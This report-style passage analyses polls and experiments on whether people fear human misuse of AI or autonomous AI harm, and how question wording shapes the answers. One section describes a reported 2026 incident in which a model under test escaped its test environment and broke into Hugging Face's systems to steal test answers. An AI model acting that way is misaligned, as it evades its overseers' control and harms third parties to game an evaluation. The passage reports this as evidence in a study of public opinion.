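The third group, however, shows that respondents weren't very sensitive to scale. The question about critical failures described accidents that would kill at least 10% of all humans, which in 2018 meant more than 750 million people. A disaster of that size should be far less likely than a wave of cyberattacks, yet respondents placed the two groups only about 12% apart. They also rated these failures as less important to manage than value alignment, although the harm would be vastly greater. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people gave less importance to a disaster they thought unlikely. Similar reasoning may explain why Germans gave extinction a modest risk score, although likelihood and risk were not correlated across all the German statements.

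In the 2018 poll, ratings depended more on who answered than on which problem they were rating. On average, 85% of Americans over 73 considered each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. Older people rated nearly all the problems higher rather than singling out one, a pattern similar to Clearer Thinking's general level of concern. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated all the problems as less important than other people did.

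These older ratings may not describe opinion in late 2026. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering the problems in the top group during their survey. Two months earlier, Facebook's chief executive had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak. In 2026, the news included AI agents breaking into computer systems without orders, which could make autonomous harm seem more likely than it did in 2018 or even 2024.

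Opinion about AI in general has changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. Less than a year earlier, Travis M. had found no link between political views and overall concern. The age pattern may have reversed too. In the October 2026 poll that News Radio 1200 WOAI covers, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. If people rank the dangers mainly by how likely they seem, more incidents with rogue agents could narrow misuse's lead, and a rise in AI-assisted crime could just as easily widen it, even if nobody's view of how bad either danger would be changed.

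## Which people the public has in mind: criminals, terrorists, hostile states and companies

Just over half of the Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll put human use of AI ahead of autonomous agents, without saying which humans they had in mind. Different culprits call for different precautions. Export controls aimed at a hostile government, for example, do nothing to stop a fraudster in Ohio, where better fraud detection might help.

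Other pollsters have named, or nearly named, a culprit in their questions. They mostly asked about one at a time, with different wording and in different years, so a higher percentage for one culprit usually doesn't show that people fear it more. Most of these polls covered only Americans.

### Criminals and hackers

Large majorities of Americans worry about the use of AI in ordinary crime. In a 2023 survey by the Harris Poll for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, 80% worried about the use of AI in cyberattacks, 78% in identity theft and 74% in deceptive political advertisements. The survey covered 2,063 adults, according to PC Gamer's *A new survey finds the public are growing increasingly wary of AI*.

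These questions are about crimes and deceptions, but who would commit them is left unspecified. Identity theft suggests a criminal, but a cyberattack could come from a gang or a foreign intelligence agency, and a candidate's own campaign could run a deceptive advertisement.

MITRE and Harris asked a vaguer question in two earlier surveys. They told respondents that AI had many applications but also potential downsides, and asked how concerned they were about several of these downsides, including AI "being used for malicious intent". In October 2021, half were very concerned (MITRE, 2022). In November 2022, 78% were very or somewhat concerned (MITRE, 2023).

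The first of these figures leaves out people who were only somewhat concerned, so the difference between them is not evidence of a steep rise. Concern was lower in 2022 than in 2021, according to MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, which surveyed about 2,000 people each year. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so fear of malicious use was common before most people had tried a chatbot.

Koetsier's *Americans are terrified about AI* reports on a survey that did name criminals. In it, 80% of Americans said AI would help criminals, and 77% were afraid that fraudsters would use AI tools to imitate their voices or faces. The blog post summarises an article Koetsier wrote for Forbes, so these figures are secondhand and deserve less weight than MITRE's. 64% of the respondents said that someone had already used their data in a scam, which may explain why the fear is so widespread.

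Such frauds can be large. In 2024, criminals impersonated the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup on a fake video call and stole $25.6 million. But even a fraud of that size is far from a catastrophe for humanity, and none of these questions mentions deaths.

### Terrorists

A terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon is a standard example of catastrophic misuse, but polls that cover both AI and terrorism don't necessarily connect them. In March 2026, Fox News asked American voters how concerned they were about a long list of issues, and 73% said they were extremely or very concerned about attacks by Islamic terrorists, 70% about attacks by other terrorists and 66% about AI.

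In the poll, 73% of voters were highly concerned about Islamic terrorism and 66% about AI, so at least 39% were highly concerned about both. But the poll doesn't show how many worried about terrorists using AI, because someone can worry about car bombs and about losing a job to AI without connecting the two.

Some pollsters ask about weapons without mentioning terrorists. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11 for its *AI Toplines* (2026), with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It found that 59% supported and 23% opposed government tests of whether AI models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses".

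Another question described a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release, partly to ensure that "bad actors" could not weaponise them. Of respondents, 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. "Bad actors" surely includes terrorists, but also criminals and hostile governments.

People may not distinguish much between these groups. In the 2021 survey, MITRE found that Americans considered ransomware and other cyberattacks on the United States similar to terrorism, crime and corporate espionage. Respondents could therefore think of the same attack when asked about terrorists as when asked about criminals.

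### Foreign governments

In a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 87% of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within the next two decades. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 43% thought it very likely and that the belief was common across demographic groups. Semafor covered the finding in October 2025 in *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*.

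This measures what people expect to happen. It was easy to say yes because the question covered twenty years and an "attack" could be anything from a stolen database to a war.

Other answers in the survey suggest that many people weren't picturing a disaster. Only 41% said AI would make national security risks worse, while 37% said it would make them better. Since 87% of adults thought an AI attack at least somewhat likely, at least 46% thought so without saying that AI would make those risks worse. They may expect AI to help defenders as much as attackers, or they may regard attacks by foreign governments as normal.

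In February 2025, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed over 2,000 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's release, MacKenzie's *Poll*, reports that 76% thought it very or somewhat likely that "foreign actors" would use AI to harm the United States. That is 11 points below Gallup's later result, but the difference doesn't show that fear grew during 2025, because the polls used different wording and surveyed different populations. "Foreign actors" is a looser term that could include a criminal gang in another country.

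Two polls from 2026 seem to disagree about how much foreign rivals matter to Americans. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose a priority for AI policy, 71% chose "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Among Democrats, 77% chose the first answer, as did 74% of Republicans.

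*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Slightly fewer than half of adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 80% said the same about keeping AI under human control.

The two results are easier to reconcile if people want to keep a dangerous tool away from an enemy but don't care much which country builds the best one. Neither question measures fear of China directly, and the format probably affected the answers too. The institute offered only one alternative, an unpopular one, while respondents in the October poll could call every goal important.

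In Britain, 59% of people see AI as a risk to national security, 45% as a risk to society and 39% as a risk to the economy, according to Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, published in September 2025 with the Tony Blair Institute. The phrase "national security" suggests foreign states or terrorists, but the question mentions neither.

### People's own government

A government can also turn AI on its own citizens. The closest recent poll question is from Fox News, which asked American voters whether "Big Tech" or "big government" was the greater threat to the nation's future. In 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35% had chosen the technology companies and 58% the government.

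A poll of 1,000 voters would have a margin of error of about 6 points on the gap between the two answers, so chance could explain the 5-point lead for Big Tech but can't plausibly explain a swing of 28 points. But the question covers everything people dislike about either institution, including taxes and social media, so the swing doesn't measure how much they fear that either would misuse AI.

In a Gallup survey, 48% of respondents opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Some people who object to their own government having these weapons evidently object more to facing a rival that has them. Some opponents may fear that the government would misuse the weapons, and others that the weapons would choose the wrong targets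 by themselves, which would not be misuse.

Many Americans also want the government to restrain the companies. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% of likely voters preferred safety standards led by the federal government, while 24% preferred standards led by companies. People who saw the government as the main culprit would probably not give it that job unless they trusted the companies even less. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe and found low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and that general trust in governments is often not high either.

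British people's unease about businesses using data seems to depend on the purpose, though this evidence isn't about AI. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 72% were comfortable with the government using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. When the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services, the figure was 77% for both.

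### AI companies

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much" trust, 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

Since 74% of adults had little or no trust in company leaders and 52% were more concerned about human use of AI than about agents, at least 26% gave both answers (74 + 52 − 100). That is at least half of those who chose human use. These people may have been thinking of company leaders when they chose human use, but they could just as well have been worried about terrorists.

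Distrust of a company can reflect three different fears. People may think its leaders would deliberately abuse AI, for example to blackmail politicians. That would be misuse, and if the leaders used AI to seize lasting control of a country, it would be an AI-enabled human takeover. People may instead think the company is careless and would sell hospitals a barely tested system, which could cause an accident. Or they may fear that it will release a system nobody can control. The damage would then be autonomous AI harm, even though humans had decided to release the system.

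Someone with any of these fears could tell Quinnipiac that they had no trust in AI leaders, as could someone who expected no disaster at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign that Americans aren't convinced AI's advances are in their interests. If she is right, much of the distrust may be about jobs and daily life.

The fear of losing control of AI is widespread. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they could show that they could control them. Only 8% disagreed.

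The best comparison of public concern about carelessness and deliberate abuse comes from the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, which surveyed 4,947 people in July and August 2024. When asked about the greatest risks of data use in society, 57% of people chose organisations failing to hold data securely, which is carelessness, and 54% chose the sale of data for profit, which is deliberate. However, selling data is a much milder offence than blackmail, and the question wasn't specifically about AI companies.

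People can also blame a company for what its customers do. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 78% of voters preferred requiring companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, while 8% preferred placing no requirements on AI systems and leaving users solely responsible for illegal activity.

When the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 17% preferred to leave responsibility with users and 63% preferred the ban. In both comparisons, few voters thought that punishing the criminal was enough. The safeguards in the first comparison were meant both to stop people from creating biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control, so the 78% can't be divided between the two dangers.

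### Comparing culprits within one poll

The AI Policy Institute's survey comes closest to covering several culprits at once, although it measured support for policies, not fear.

| Policy | Culprit or danger in the question | Support or agree | Oppose or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | AI systems | 84% | 7% |
| Safety tests before release | "Bad actors" | 71% | 13% |
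| Cybersecurity rules for AI companies | Foreign governments | 70% | 14% |
| Limits on sharing AI software and hardware | China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 16% |

The institute asked voters whether they agreed with a statement that there was a serious risk of losing control, and it gave no argument against. For the other three policies, it also presented the critics' case, such as the cost to companies. Because of this difference, the table doesn't establish that voters fear rogue AI more than they fear human culprits, and Quinnipiac found the opposite.

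It is fairer to compare those three with each other. Support was almost the same whether the culprits were unnamed bad actors or foreign governments trying to obtain American AI. The slightly lower support for export limits may reflect doubts about the policy, such as the critics' argument that the limits would push other countries to develop their own AI industries.

None of these polls shows that people fear terrorists or hostile states more than criminals, because none used comparable questions for all three. In the Clearer Thinking study, scams ranked one place above authoritarian control, which roughly compares criminals with oppressive regimes, but there was no separate category for terrorists.

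It is also unclear how many of the people who put human use first are thinking of a catastrophe. Large majorities worry about identity theft and cyberattacks, which are ordinary crimes by comparison, but the numbers can fall sharply when pollsters ask about something much worse. In the October 2026 poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The extinction question doesn't name a culprit either. To find out whom people blame for the worst outcomes, pollsters would have to ask about the same harm with different culprits, for example how likely criminals, terrorists and foreign governments each are to kill thousands of people with AI.

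## What people say in their own words

In *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey by the American polling company Civiqs, 14% of respondents to an open-ended question worried mainly about malicious use by "bad actors" and 8% about AI becoming autonomous.

Civiqs asked members of its online panel in what ways they thought AI was unsafe and collected 4,565 typed answers. An AI system helped sort these into 11 categories, and staff reviewed the results. Each answer went into one category, based on the concern the person expressed most strongly. Civiqs left out the few people who didn't think AI was unsafe or seemed confused, and weighted the rest to match registered voters.

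Chance is a poor explanation for the 6-point gap between misuse and rogue AI in a sample this large. But 78% of the answers fell into neither category. The most common complaint, at 21%, was that AI makes mistakes and spreads false information. Pollsters who offer only misuse and rogue AI as options are asking most people to rank two dangers they wouldn't have mentioned first.

People also blamed humans in answers that Civiqs put in other categories. Another 8% of respondents worried mainly about deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud, which usually involve someone who means to deceive. One person in the job-loss category wrote that "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". Others suspected programmers of building their own politics into AI. These answers describe harm done by people, but not all of it is misuse, since an employer who replaces staff with software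 may not want to hurt anyone.

### How the categories change the order

A second American survey appears to reverse the result. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. Of these, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI and 11% its use for crime or other nefarious purposes. The most common reason, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships.

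The two surveys had different respondents and counted answers differently. Pew could count one answer under several themes, while Civiqs counted each answer only once. More importantly, Pew's control theme covers answers that Civiqs would have split between AI becoming autonomous and a separate category, "lack of control and regulation", which made up 12% of Civiqs's answers. Regrouping Civiqs's categories is enough to reverse the order.

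| Grouping | People misusing AI | AI out of control |
|---|---|---|
| Civiqs, as published | 14% | 8% |
| Civiqs, with lack of regulation added to autonomous AI | 14% | 20% |
| Civiqs, with deepfakes and fraud also added to misuse | 22% | 20% |
| Pew, as published | 11% | 17% |

The published Civiqs grouping is the best of these for comparing misuse with autonomous AI harm, because answers about regulation often aren't about rogue AI. Some respondents in the regulation category complained that companies were chasing profit and neglecting safety. The man Pew quotes on control expected society to be "too slow to regulate" a fast-moving technology. These people blame careless companies and slow governments, and it is unclear whether they expect the resulting harm to come from criminals, accidents or the AI itself.

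Some of Pew's respondents did have rogue machines in mind. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that a notable share of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She suggested that such films had primed people to fear AI decades before chatbots existed, and that people hadn't been primed to fear smartphones in the same way. Civiqs also found many references to *The Terminator* among the 8% who feared autonomous AI.

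In Britain, few people name AI when asked what could cause human extinction. For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within 100 years. They estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov included AI in a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose it. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and that others may worry about looking silly if they name it.

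The British survey doesn't show who people thought would be responsible, because Elsey and Moss put every mention of AI or robots into one category. A terrorist using an AI system and an AI system that turned against its makers would count the same. They had a separate category for human-caused pandemics, and a similar distinction for AI would have been useful, though many answers may have been too short to classify.

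### Why some people reject the warning about extinction

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, provides the best evidence on why people doubt that AI is an extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans recruited through an online platform and asked them to explain their reaction.

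The researchers analysed the answers of the 342 people who disagreed, including those who disagreed only somewhat. One researcher coded the answers by theme, and a second reviewed and recoded them. An answer could fall under several themes. They counted only what a person explicitly wrote. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" didn't count as a denial that AI would cause extinction, though it might seem to imply one.

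| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

People probably gave the first reason largely because the statement prompts them to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could take AI very seriously and still object to that comparison.

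Only about 17 people said AI wasn't capable of such harm, typically because it wasn't intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough. About ten called the fear science fiction. These are small shares of a group that made up less than a third of the sample. Rethink Priorities didn't weight the answers to represent the American population, and it warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may invent plausible ones when asked.

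The researchers had no category for the view that the real danger is people using AI, so the share who held it is unknown. But some of the published answers express it. One person saw a much greater danger in governments that use AI against their own citizens. Another called AI a tool that could be used for harm, but not for extinction. Rethink Priorities quotes both as examples of people who rejected the risk of extinction but still saw other risks.

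The answers about control are harder to interpret. About 30 people said that humans would keep AI under control, many because they thought a machine could only do what someone programmed it to do. If so, any deliberate harm would have to start with a person. But these respondents mostly offered the point as reassurance and didn't consider what the person in control might want.

### The argument from sentience

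A few respondents came close to arguing that only people can be dangerous because AI has no feelings. One thought that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". Another thought AI nowhere near "free-thinking enough to be dangerous" and saw a need only for measures against "humans using it fraudulently". Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

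1. Nothing sets out to harm people without a motive.
2. Motives come from feelings, such as hatred, fear or ambition.
3. AI has no feelings.
4. So AI has no motive to harm people, and only humans can be the danger.

The usual reply accepts that AI has no feelings but denies that it would need them to harm people. A system can pursue a goal in the sense that it chooses actions that bring about a particular result and tries others when those fail. A chess program does this without wanting to win. A more capable system that pursues a goal in the same way may harm people because the harm helps it reach the goal, or because nothing in the goal counts against the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats whether AI will hate humanity as the wrong question.

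The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Instead of solving the test, the model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. Such an attack doesn't require a grudge against the company, because the answers would help the model pass.

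Nobody at OpenAI ordered or wanted the attack, so it fits the definition of autonomous AI harm, and a rule against malicious users wouldn't have prevented it. A sceptic could respond that people were still the real cause, since OpenAI's staff had set the test and switched off the model's safeguards. That is a fair reason to blame OpenAI, but it doesn't make the attack a case of human misuse.

The argument also fails at its last step. Even if AI could never have a motive, humans wouldn't be the only possible danger, because accidents don't require a motive. For example, an AI agent could black out a city by accidentally overloading a power line.

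The argument does count against the film villain, a machine that turns on humanity out of resentment or fear. Many people who are afraid of rogue AI seem to picture something similar. Civiqs describes respondents who feared that AI would become sentient and act in its own interests. Both they and the doubters seem to assume that AI would need feelings to be dangerous, though they disagree about whether it will ever have them. Some AI experts also reject the film villain. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one listed conscious AI trying to eliminate humans as a top misconception, and another was more worried about "evil corporations".

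### Whether a mind makes AI seem more dangerous

Experiments suggest that AI seems threatening more reliably when it can act independently than when it has feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about an imaginary office assistant, Corion. In one version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In another, it couldn't act independently but felt intense pleasure at the breeze. In the others, it had both abilities or neither. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations.

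Describing Corion as autonomous increased the perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, while describing it as sentient did so in only one of three. In that experiment, participants read whether Corion had feelings but not whether it could act independently, and they tended to assume that a Corion with feelings could. Participants who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had none. When Pauketat and colleagues described the two abilities separately, sentience had no detectable effect on perceived harm.

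People who read about an AI system that acted by itself became more worried on average, and there was no sign that the effect depended on whether the system also had feelings. This is some evidence against the idea that the public fears AI only if it has feelings. But the effects were small. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and in the largest it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the answers. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants were more afraid of AI or of the people using it.

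Blame differs from fear, and people place most of it on humans even when an AI system seems to have a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 101 people to divide responsibility for an AI system that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half read that the system was an ordinary algorithm, and the others read that it was "Tony", an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Tony received 10.2% of the blame, compared with 5.8% for the algorithm. The company received 23.2% when the system was Tony and 29.5% when it was the algorithm. Both differences barely reached statistical significance on a lenient test, so they could easily be due to chance.

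The fall in the company's share may also be a result of the format. In an earlier experiment, Joo let participants rate each party's fault separately, so blaming the AI more didn't require blaming anyone else less. Participants again blamed the humanlike AI more, but they didn't blame the programmers and the company any less and, if anything, blamed them slightly more. This matches the difference between forced-choice and separate-rating polls.

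Milder humanlike language may make no difference. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles that described AI either in humanlike terms, such as how models "think", or in plain terms, such as the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. Overall, the wording had little or no effect on these rankings or on fears of losing control of AI. The articles didn't give an AI a name and a hobby, which may be why the results differ from Joo's.

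People can also blame a human for a real action by an AI system. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to questions about AI. According to one question, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent. Although the question attributed this to Grok, many respondents blamed Musk personally. However, the question named Musk, and many respondents already had strong feelings about him.

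### The focus groups of July and August 2026

A real incident seems to do more than warnings from the people who build AI to persuade people that it could cause a catastrophe, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to understand their reactions to messages about AI risk. Participants listened to scripts for and against safety rules and turned a dial to show how they reacted to each part. The main conclusion is that a case for safety rules can appeal to both conservatives and liberals.

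The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

Slingshot's interviews, from a few months earlier, suggest why such warnings might fail to persuade people. Respondents heard Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and were asked whether they trusted him to manage the risks. The warning made an impression on many of them, but a majority didn't trust him. Several pointed out the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. But this doesn't explain why conservatives were harder to persuade than liberals.

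For the second round, Engagious replaced the company heads with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Participants of both ideologies now found catastrophic risks plausible. Most hadn't heard of the attack, even though outlets such as ABC News had covered it in July, and many were horrified. Some brought up *The Terminator*, *2001* and other science fiction, but the new script had mentioned Hollywood, so these references were less spontaneous than the film references in Pew's survey.

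The story is good evidence against some of the objections from 2023. It is hard to maintain that AI only does what people tell it to, or that a system escaping control is pure science fiction, after one has broken out of a test and attacked a company. The story is much weaker evidence against doubts that AI would cause extinction. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of AI escaping human control, but that the immediate consequences were limited. Getting from stolen test answers to human extinction takes several more steps, and the attack doesn't show that any of them are likely.

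The focus groups are also limited evidence. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers can't check its description of the effect as "sizable". Focus groups are usually small and don't represent the public. Engagious also added the attack to the script at the same time as it acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked better. The attack may well have persuaded people, as Engagious believes, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

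Engagious also did not measure whether people became more afraid of AI or of the humans who use it. Its recommended script covers three future dangers: humans using AI to cause a catastrophe, humans using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening people by itself. The attack is an example of the third, but a participant who learns that AI can break into a company's computers might reasonably become more afraid of hackers. Conservatives were already more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get AI chips and use them against the United States.

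People can also become more worried about AI without changing their minds about who is responsible for the harm it causes. In a separate part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues had 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers, and it was inconclusive for the AI itself.

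## How question wording and framing change the answer

American pollsters worded their questions about the dangers of AI in many ways in September and October 2026, but most questions didn't specify who or what would cause the harm. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of adults thought AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society", which could come from people or from AI itself (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC) asked how important it was to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

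| Poll | Question, as published | Format | Danger named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" | Forced choice | Misuse and autonomous AI | Human use 52%, agents 33% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Rating of worry | Threat to survival, no culprit | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
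| CBS News, September | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Rating of worry | Autonomous AI | Most worry |
| Politico, via Landymore, September | How likely it is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Rating of likelihood | Destruction of humanity, no culprit | About two thirds see at least a "moderate" chance |
| Reuters, September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | Judgement of companies | Serious harm, no culprit | 73% say they have not |
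| AP-NORC, via Labow, September | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | Rating of importance | None | About 80% extremely or very important |
| YouGov, September | How serious the risks of AI are | Rating of seriousness | None | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| ABC News and others, via News Radio 1200 WOAI, October | How high the risk is that AI will lead to hacking of secure systems | Rating of risk | Hacking, no culprit | 73% high risk |
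| ABC News and others, October | How high the risk is of human extinction from the growth of AI | Rating of risk | Extinction, no culprit | 33% high risk |

Several of the published accounts paraphrase the questions, so respondents may have heard or read slightly different wording. Only Quinnipiac's first question and the CBS question mention AI acting by itself. Five of the others describe a harm without specifying its cause, so someone worried about terrorists and someone worried about rogue AI could give the same answers.

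### Why wanting human control doesn't show whom people fear

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans giving this answer. Of all the results, this one looks the most like a fear of rogue AI. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

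Quinnipiac conducted its poll on almost the same days, and 52% of its respondents were more concerned about human use of AI, while only a third were more concerned about autonomous agents. If both polls describe the public accurately, at least 32% of adults (52 + 80 − 100) are more concerned about human use and also consider human control highly important. They make up about six in ten of those more concerned about human use.

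People who mainly fear human misuse of AI can still have good reasons to want AI under human control. They may think a closely supervised system is harder for a criminal to hijack, or they may not have a disaster in mind. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks, which would give him a good reason to want a human in control of the truck.

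Human control of AI also doesn't prevent misuse by the people who control it. The question doesn't specify which people should have control, so someone who distrusts AI companies and someone who distrusts the military could both call human control extremely important.

Only about half of respondents said the same about promoting technological innovation, so they weren't calling every goal important. The demand for human control therefore seems real, but it is a preference about how to run AI, not a ranking of what would cause a disaster. News coverage can blur this distinction. Ortutay and Sanders report the result just after a paragraph on AI models that could evade human control and hurt humanity, so readers might think it measures fear of such models.

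### Why comparing polls is a poor test of wording

Differences between polls that asked similar questions may not come from wording, because polls also differ in when they took place, how they recruited people and what they asked beforehand. In April 2023, YouGov used exactly the same wording in two polls to ask Americans whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second. The second figure comes from only about a third of a sample of 1,000, but its margin of error is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. YouGov notes that the first poll came shortly after an open letter calling for the pause.

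Two polls from September 2026 asked respondents to choose between AI safety and another priority, and the gaps between the answers differed. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of Americans considered it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose maintaining a lead over other countries, a gap of 50 points. The gap was 67 points when Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation.

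This 17-point difference is too large to be chance, and it is almost as large as misuse's 19-point lead over autonomous agents. The wording may explain it, but so may the survey method, because Reuters and Ipsos surveyed people online and Quinnipiac interviewed them by telephone. Another pollster who asked about misuse and rogue AI in slightly different words could easily find a lead of 5 points or 30 points.

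A framing experiment avoids this problem by giving different wordings to random groups within the same survey. YouGov did this in its second poll on the pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the open letter's warning of "profound risks", and 60% when it added the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with only about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about 7 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

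### What the question calls the AI

Quinnipiac asked about "autonomous AI agents" and CBS about "AI models". The word "autonomous" may make the danger more vivid. Pauketat and colleagues found that people rated AI as slightly more harmful after reading about an imaginary office assistant that could act independently. "Agent" might have the opposite effect on people who don't know the technical term, because an agent in ordinary English usually acts on someone's behalf. Neither Quinnipiac nor CBS tested the effect of its wording, so any effect on the split between misuse and rogue AI is only an inference.

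*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* describes the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, which provides some evidence that the name used for AI affects people's answers. In 2023, people rated from 0 to 100 how far AI had various mental abilities. They gave "robots/AIs" an average of 67 for thinking analytically and 37 for having feelings, but gave "large language models", the technology behind chatbots, only 58 and 32. People might therefore imagine something less capable of acting by itself when a poll asks about "models" than when it asks about "AI".

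In the same survey, adding the word "sentient" raised agreement by between 3 and 19 points across ten pairs of statements. For example, 56% agreed that AIs deserve respect, but 71% agreed when the statement was about sentient AIs.

However, these statements were about how people should treat AI, not how dangerous it is. Someone may be kinder to a machine with feelings without fearing it more. The comparison is also weaker than an experiment because the two versions went to separate samples in different waves of the survey, not to random groups within one wave. It shows that one word can matter a great deal, but not that "sentient" would make more people choose rogue AI over misuse.

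### Who suffers, and how badly

The AIMS survey also shows that people's answers depend on who might be harmed. In 2023, 75% of Americans agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, 70% to people in the United States, and 59% to them personally. The same people rated all three statements, so differences between samples can't explain the 16-point range.

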